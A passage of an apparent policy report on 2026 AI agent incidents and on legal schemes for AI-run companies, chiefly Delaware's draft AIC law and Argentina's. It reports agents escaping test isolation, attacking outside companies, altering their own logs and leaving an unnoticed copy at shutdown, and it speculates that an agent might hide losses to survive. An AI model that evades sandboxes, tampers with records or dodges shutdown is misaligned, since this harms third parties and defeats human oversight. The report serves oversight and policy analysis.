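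*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work by three outside researchers at OpenAI's offices, with the company's permission. Two of the researchers work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, so they did not investigate why earlier warnings had failed.

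The three researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6, one of the models involved. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. They found no evidence that the model had played this down on purpose. Still, it is awkward for an investigation to depend on a model from the same family as its subject, especially after the experience with Seymour Cash.

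### Anthropic's incidents and the pattern across companies

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

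This error undermined oversight in a different way, because people who believe that a test is sealed off have little reason to check whether it is affecting anyone outside. The models' instructions contained the same error. Anthropic still considered the models' behaviour misaligned, but a human employee told that a target was fake might also have attacked it.

Other developers have had similar problems. Meta confirmed that one of its models hacked another company during a test, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) reports a case at Google. METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and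 let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the findings.

We can't tell from these counts how often oversight works, because the companies run enormous numbers of tests and a test that someone stopped in time would rarely make the news. The cases also come from tests designed to bring out hacking skills, with some protections turned off. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100. An ordinary business that uses AI agents for its accounts should therefore face a much lower risk of this failure, though it may have fewer people able to recognise it.

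### Whom the authorities held responsible

So far, the authorities have pursued the companies. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. Britain's regulators called the trader's typing error the immediate cause of Citigroup's losses but fined the subsidiary for the weak controls that let the order through.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). OpenAI had described the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The agents did exploit previously unknown flaws, which supports that description. But OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and its staff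 had found agents in control of an internal system three days before the attack began to develop.

The European Commission also plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report in December 2026. It may face a dispute over whether it has the power to do so. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) cites lawyers who argue that a research exemption covers such tests.

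These actions fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone poorly, because the authorities did not penalize the technician who missed a server or the trader who clicked "OK". Unlike the students in the blame experiments, regulators had months to investigate and rules aimed at companies. The people nearest to a failure may still lose their jobs or reputations, which wouldn't appear in records of official penalties. A law that made a named human supervisor responsible for AI agents could also shift more of the blame to that person.

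### What automatic limits can and cannot replace

At Citigroup, hard blocks and automatic suspensions stopped hundreds of orders while the monitoring teams were still trying to work out what had happened. At Knight, where the router had no such limit, people saw the problem but could not stop it for 45 minutes. Directors can do little about losses that grow within seconds once the operation is running. They have to decide beforehand how much the operation may lose, connect that limit to a mechanism that stops it, and have someone test the connection.

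Limits are harder to enforce on AI agents, because the agents may look for ways around them. Knight's router would have stopped at a cap because it could do nothing else. OpenAI's agents treated their isolation from the internet as an obstacle to their task and found several ways past it over about two months. A spending cap may hold better if a bank enforces it outside the agents' reach, but an agent could still get around it if it can open another account or persuade an employee to pay.

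Limits also need a rule for what happens when an agent breaks one. OpenAI made repairs after the breach of 5 July and restarted the tests two days later. A rule requiring all related tests to stop until someone independent of the tests had explained the breach might have prevented the attack. It would have taken the decision away from on-call staff, who had to judge an unfamiliar warning during a busy run of tests. But some harmless breaches would also stop work for days, so a company under pressure to release its next model would be tempted to relax the rule.

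## Draft laws for companies managed by AI

Delaware and Argentina have both drafted laws for companies that AI agents could run without human staff. Neither draft had become law by early December 2026.

The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft dated 2 June, is the more detailed of the two. Its first part sets up a regulatory sandbox, a temporary programme in which companies try something new under state supervision and may be excused from some rules. Its second part creates the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which could at first exist only inside the sandbox.

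### Who would own and run an AIC

An AI agent would manage the AIC and conduct its business "without routine human supervision or intervention". The AIC would have no board of directors and exactly one owner, which the draft calls the member. The member can be a person or a Delaware company, but only organisations can apply to the sandbox, and the applicant has to become the AIC's owner. Every AIC in the trial would therefore be a wholly owned subsidiary, and two layers of limited liability would usually protect the people behind it from its debts.

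The owner must give the state a contact person and may appoint an individual to act on its behalf, but neither person has to understand the agent or watch it. The owner owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, but only the owner may sue in the AIC's name, so enforcing those duties would require the owner to sue itself.

If the AIC loses its agent, the owner has 30 days to appoint another and must run the business itself in the meantime. An owner without staff who know the work would struggle to run it.

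A committee with ten voting members would decide who may enter the sandbox. Delaware's Secretary of State would chair it, and the state's attorney general and chief justice would have seats. The committee could exempt an applicant from state regulations and licensing requirements if the responsible agency agreed, but not from criminal or consumer protection law. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the AIC could do business only with organisations, not with consumers.

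Banking is the only business the draft prohibits. When Spotlight Delaware asked the principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he conceded that it could but said he didn't believe a company would do that. The committee could also refuse such an application.

### Records, presumed knowledge and the off switch

The agent must document every action in a signed record. The owner may read all the AIC's records and must keep them for at least two years after the trial. State officials may inspect them, but nobody is required to read them. An agent that made 600 decisions an hour around the clock would produce more than five million records a year. It would also write its own log and might alter it, as OpenAI's agents did.

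Courts would presume that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or could derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". They would also presume that the agent intended its actions and the consequences an ordinarily prudent person would foresee. Claims such as fraud depend on what the defendant knew or meant, and these presumptions solve the problem of proving what a language model meant. The AIC could no longer defend itself by saying that no human knew. But the presumptions don't extend to the owner, so on their own they only make it easier to win money from the AIC.

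They are also very broad. A model trained on much of the internet could derive a huge number of facts, such as which cleaning products react dangerously with each other. The draft doesn't specify what evidence would overcome the presumption.

Applicants must also swear that they have "the technical and operational ability to terminate" the agent when the trial ends, or sooner if the state suspends it. They must describe their emergency measures, and the committee must decide whether their plan to monitor and stop the test is sufficient. This is the draft's most direct attempt to make sure that orders take effect, but it sets no deadline for a shutdown and doesn't require a practice run. A practice run might reveal a copy of the agent that the owner had missed, as OpenAI missed one in July 2026.

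### When the law would protect the owner

Section 81-303 gives an AIC's owner ordinary limited liability and adds stronger protection. If the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time, its owner is not liable for what it did "solely on the basis that the AIC was an instrumentality of the member". The same applies to claims under agency law, which can make one party pay for what another does on its behalf.

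Claimants who use the instrumentality argument try to pierce the corporate veil by showing that a subsidiary was only the parent's tool. A sole owner that picked the agent and set its goals would be highly vulnerable to both kinds of claim. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is companies' incentive to take part.

To count as adequately capitalised, an AIC must:

- be able to continue as a going concern;
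- have sufficient capital for its kind of business;
- be able to pay its debts as they fall due;
- have assets that exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum amount;
- hold at least that minimum in cash or something close to cash.

The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure.

Even if the AIC has enough capital, the owner is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law. The owner is also liable if it caused or allowed the AIC to do business that the owner knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose.

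"Wilful" has an unusually wide meaning here, covering violations by someone who merely should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct, which is closer to carelessness. It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. If the agent broke the law, a claimant might rely on the agent's presumed knowledge and would then only have to show that the owner had "used" the AIC to break it.

The shield does not cover the owner's own conduct. An owner that wrote careless instructions for the agent could face direct parent liability, much as Cape did over asbestos. It would be harder to sue an owner that bought a finished agent from a vendor and left it alone.

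### Who pays for a $5 million loss

Suppose the minimum is $200,000, and an AIC that books freight for manufacturers has $1 million in cash and no debts. One night its agent makes the same mistake thousands of times and costs its customers $5 million. The AIC has no insurance, since the draft allows insurance but doesn't require it. The table shows who would pay under section 81-303 if the owner had enough money.

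| What the owner did | AIC pays | Owner pays | Customers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched the agent but missed the mistake | $1 million | Nothing | $4 million |
| Never watched | $1 million | Nothing | $4 million |
| Saw that the loss-making business was outside the stated purpose and allowed it | $1 million | $4 million | Nothing |
| Never watched, but should have known that the business was outside the purpose | $1 million | $4 million | Nothing |
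| Knowingly took out $900,000 beforehand | $100,000 | $100,000, and perhaps another $4.8 million | Up to $4.8 million |

In the last case, the owner could lawfully have withdrawn almost $800,000 if the rest was enough capital for a freight business. It has to return the other $100,000. It also loses the extra shield, because the AIC was not adequately capitalised when the agent made the mistake. Losing the shield doesn't automatically make the owner liable for the remaining $4.8 million. The customers would still have to persuade a court to pierce the veil, though an owner that had knowingly drained the company would have a weak defence.

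Other parts of the draft could change all these results. The owner must add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and a creditor may enforce this duty. After the mistake, the AIC owes $5 million and has $1 million, so it would need just over $4.2 million more to meet the definition again. Read literally, this duty would make even a blameless owner cover the whole loss, which would remove most of the protection of limited liability.

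A court might well reject that reading, because section 81-303 protects the owner from paying the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". But that protection covers only liability that arises "solely" from being the owner, and a creditor could argue that the duty to add capital is a separate obligation. A company would want to settle this question before forming an AIC.

It would also want to know how much capital is "sufficient". A judge would decide this afterward, when $1 million of capital looks small beside a $5 million loss.

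The customers might receive less than the $1 million. The AIC must reimburse the owner for the cost of claims brought against the owner in that role, unless they arise from certain breaches of the owner's duties. It may also pay the owner's legal fees in advance. If those fees came to $300,000, the customers could be left with $700,000.

### Whether it pays the owner to look

When an AIC makes an ordinary mistake within its stated purpose, careful monitoring does not reduce what the owner owes. The owner's main financial reason to monitor is to protect its investment in the AIC.

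Suppose watching costs $50,000 a year and reduces the annual chance of the $5 million mistake from 10% to 2%. This prevents an average of $400,000 of harm a year. If the AIC holds $1 million, watching saves the owner an average of $80,000 a year, which is more than it costs. If the AIC holds only $200,000, watching saves the owner $16,000, which is less than it costs. The owner breaks even when the AIC holds $625,000. Whether owners watch at all could depend on the minimum an AIC must hold, which the draft leaves blank.

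The "should have known" tests are meant for cases where the owner could otherwise plead ignorance. If only actual knowledge counted, an owner would be safest never opening the log. Under the draft, a claimant can argue that a reasonable owner would have looked, since the owner had access to every record and a committee-approved plan to monitor the agent. The owner can reply that the law describes these agents as working without routine supervision, and nobody knows which argument courts would prefer.

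Whether watching is worthwhile for an owner also depends on how courts treat owners who looked and missed something. Suppose the AIC with $200,000 has the same costs and probabilities as before, but the $5 million loss comes from business outside its stated purpose. If courts excuse owners who checked carefully, watching is worthwhile as long as courts hold at least 7% of the owners who didn't watch liable. If courts always hold the watching owner liable because the log proves that it looked, that figure rises to 27%.

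An owner could also reduce this risk by describing the AIC's purpose broadly, so that less business can fall outside it, although the draft calls for a "reasonably detailed" description. The test also depends on the kind of business, not how well the agent does it, so an agent whose purpose is booking freight would stay within that purpose even if it booked freight disastrously.

### The case for AI companies

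Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that autonomous commerce is already possible and that banning it would fail. If the United States provides no accountable legal form for it, they expect it to move offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. A registered company would give victims an identifiable defendant, and its records would make it possible to trace what the agent did.

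Both writers have a stake in the plan. Nay founded Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership developing it, and Patibanda-Sanchez is the Secretary of State who would chair the committee. She has said a new type of company would be a "huge benefit" to Delaware's revenues. According to Spotlight Delaware, company taxes and fees already bring in more than $2 billion, about a third of the state's revenue. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year.

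Their argument is strongest for agents that nobody can trace to an owner. But someone who wants to stay anonymous is unlikely to apply to a committee that includes the attorney general. If an established company runs its agents itself, victims can already sue it and claim against all its assets. Moving the agents into an AIC could leave victims with only $200,000 to claim against.

The draft does protect some customers. Before doing business, the AIC has to tell customers that it is a temporary test, that Delaware doesn't endorse it and that its owner has a liability shield. A manufacturer could then refuse to deal with the AIC unless the owner guaranteed its debts. Someone injured by a truck the agent sent out would have had no chance to ask for a guarantee.

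The legal paper *How to Count AIs* offers a further argument for such companies. An AI agent can be copied, split up or merged with others, so a victim may be unable to tell which agent caused the harm. The paper proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI would run. The A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued, so the victim could sue it without identifying the agent responsible.

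This would have been useful in a case like the attack on Hugging Face if nobody had known whose agents were involved. But it gives owners no more reason to supervise unless the A-corp has enough money to lose.

### Objections and the state of the bill

Jenkins (2026), in *Delaware Contemplates an "Artificial Intelligence Company"*, reports that Ann Lipton, writing on the Business Law Prof Blog, questions whether an AIC would really give owners the intended protection. The duty to add capital is one reason to take that doubt seriously. Jenkins himself objects that he can't see why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* suggests that AICs could also pose an entirely new challenge for insurers of company directors and officers.

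Hoel and Aguirre want a human to have real control over any company that AI runs. The draft gives the owner formal authority to change the agent, read every record and dissolve the AIC. But to avoid creating another nominee director, officials would have to test whether the person in charge can spot a serious error and stop the agent.

On 26 October 2026, James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, to request documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

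*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that nobody had introduced the draft in Delaware's legislature as of 19 November. A state representative who helped develop the plan told Spotlight Delaware that lawmakers wouldn't consider it until 2027. The draft needs votes from three-fifths of the members of both houses because it creates a tax and fees. If it passes, the state will have up to six months to start the programme, and the law will expire after three years unless lawmakers extend it.

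Quinn also points out that many of the records companies give the regulators would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. The committee has to publish a final report on the trial, but outsiders would have trouble checking it.

### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government has proposed something similar without a trial period. The May draft of the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026) would replace the country's 1972 companies law. Under Article 14, a company is "automated" if it does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no human staff for its ordinary operation. Such a company must include the word "Automatizada" in its name and is liable with its own assets for harm its systems cause.

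Article 14 does not require a log, an off switch or a minimum amount of capital. It also does not make clear whether a human has to be in charge. Article 11 still requires the main types of company to publish the names of their administrators.

Courts could make the owners pay if someone used the company to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, even without proof of intent to defraud, but they would have to apply this exception narrowly. Owners who took part in the harmful acts would be personally liable according to how far they intervened and what they knew. Tying liability to intervention and knowledge gives owners more reason to avoid finding out what the company is doing than Delaware's "should have known" wording does.

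The proposal led to a public argument between President Javier Milei and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Harari warned that legal status would give AI-run companies access to financial, economic and political systems, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over 'non-human companies' as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* reports his concern that these companies could evade human oversight.

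Milei replied in the Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) that greater risks strengthen the case for legal status, since someone cheated by an AI could at least claim against a company's assets. This helps only if the company has any. Milei also thought AI companies might be more cautious than human executives, because bankruptcy would be like death to them. He offered no evidence for this, and an agent determined to survive might equally hide its losses, as Leeson did.

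The Senate's general legislation committee held a hearing on the bill on 24 June but issued no report (Muñoz, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, 2026). Critics worried about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. In August the government decided to revise the bill, mainly the part on automated companies (El Día, *Reformar las reformas*, 2026). It had not become law by late September, when experts said it would turn Argentina into a "laboratory of artificial impunity" (ABC Color, *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*, 2026).

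*Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, a separate bill from the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, also covers automated companies, but its title includes "human responsibility".

### No excuse that the AI acted alone

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. The claimant still has to prove the case, and the defendant can still argue, for example, that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

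The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has taken a similar position. In September 2024 Lina Khan, its chair at the time, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". On that view, a company is as responsible for an AI agent that deceives customers as it would be for a salesperson who did the same.

An AIC could weaken AB 316. If the freight company used the agent directly, it could not blame the agent in a California court. If it put the agent in an AIC, it could argue that the AIC had used the agent and that the freight company only owned the AIC. The customers would have to show that the freight company had also developed, modified or used the agent, which should be easier if the company's own engineers had set it up. Under the Delaware draft, Delaware law decides whether an owner is liable for an AIC's debts, so courts might also have to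 settle which state's rules apply.

### Better supervision or a different payer

| Proposal | What people might do differently | What changes only in who is blamed or pays |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware's AIC | Owners put money at risk, keep records and prepare to stop the agent | The agent's presumed knowledge makes the AIC pay, while the shield can leave victims with the rest |
| A-corp | Customers can check which company they are dealing with | Victims have one company to sue, whichever agent was at fault |
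| Hoel and Aguirre's human in control | Someone can stop the agent, if officials test this | Without a test, a named person may simply take the blame |
| Argentina's automated company | Customers see the label and may take more care | The company pays from whatever assets it has |
| California's AB 316 and the FTC's position | Developers and users have more reason to test their agents | Defendants lose an excuse, even if they could have done little to prevent the harm |

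Changing who pays can also change behaviour, as the rise in pollution after *Bestfoods* suggests. The effect depends on whether the cost falls on someone who could have prevented the harm. AB 316 puts pressure on developers and users, who can test an agent before they release it. Delaware's presumptions about what an agent knows and intends put pressure on the owner only through the money in the AIC.

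Delaware could require more of owners without rewriting the draft, because the committee may attach conditions when it approves a test. The committee could require an owner to practise shutting the agent down, plant harmless errors to see whether anyone notices, or hold capital in proportion to the largest loss the agent could plausibly cause. Each condition would make the sandbox less attractive to the companies Delaware hopes will apply.
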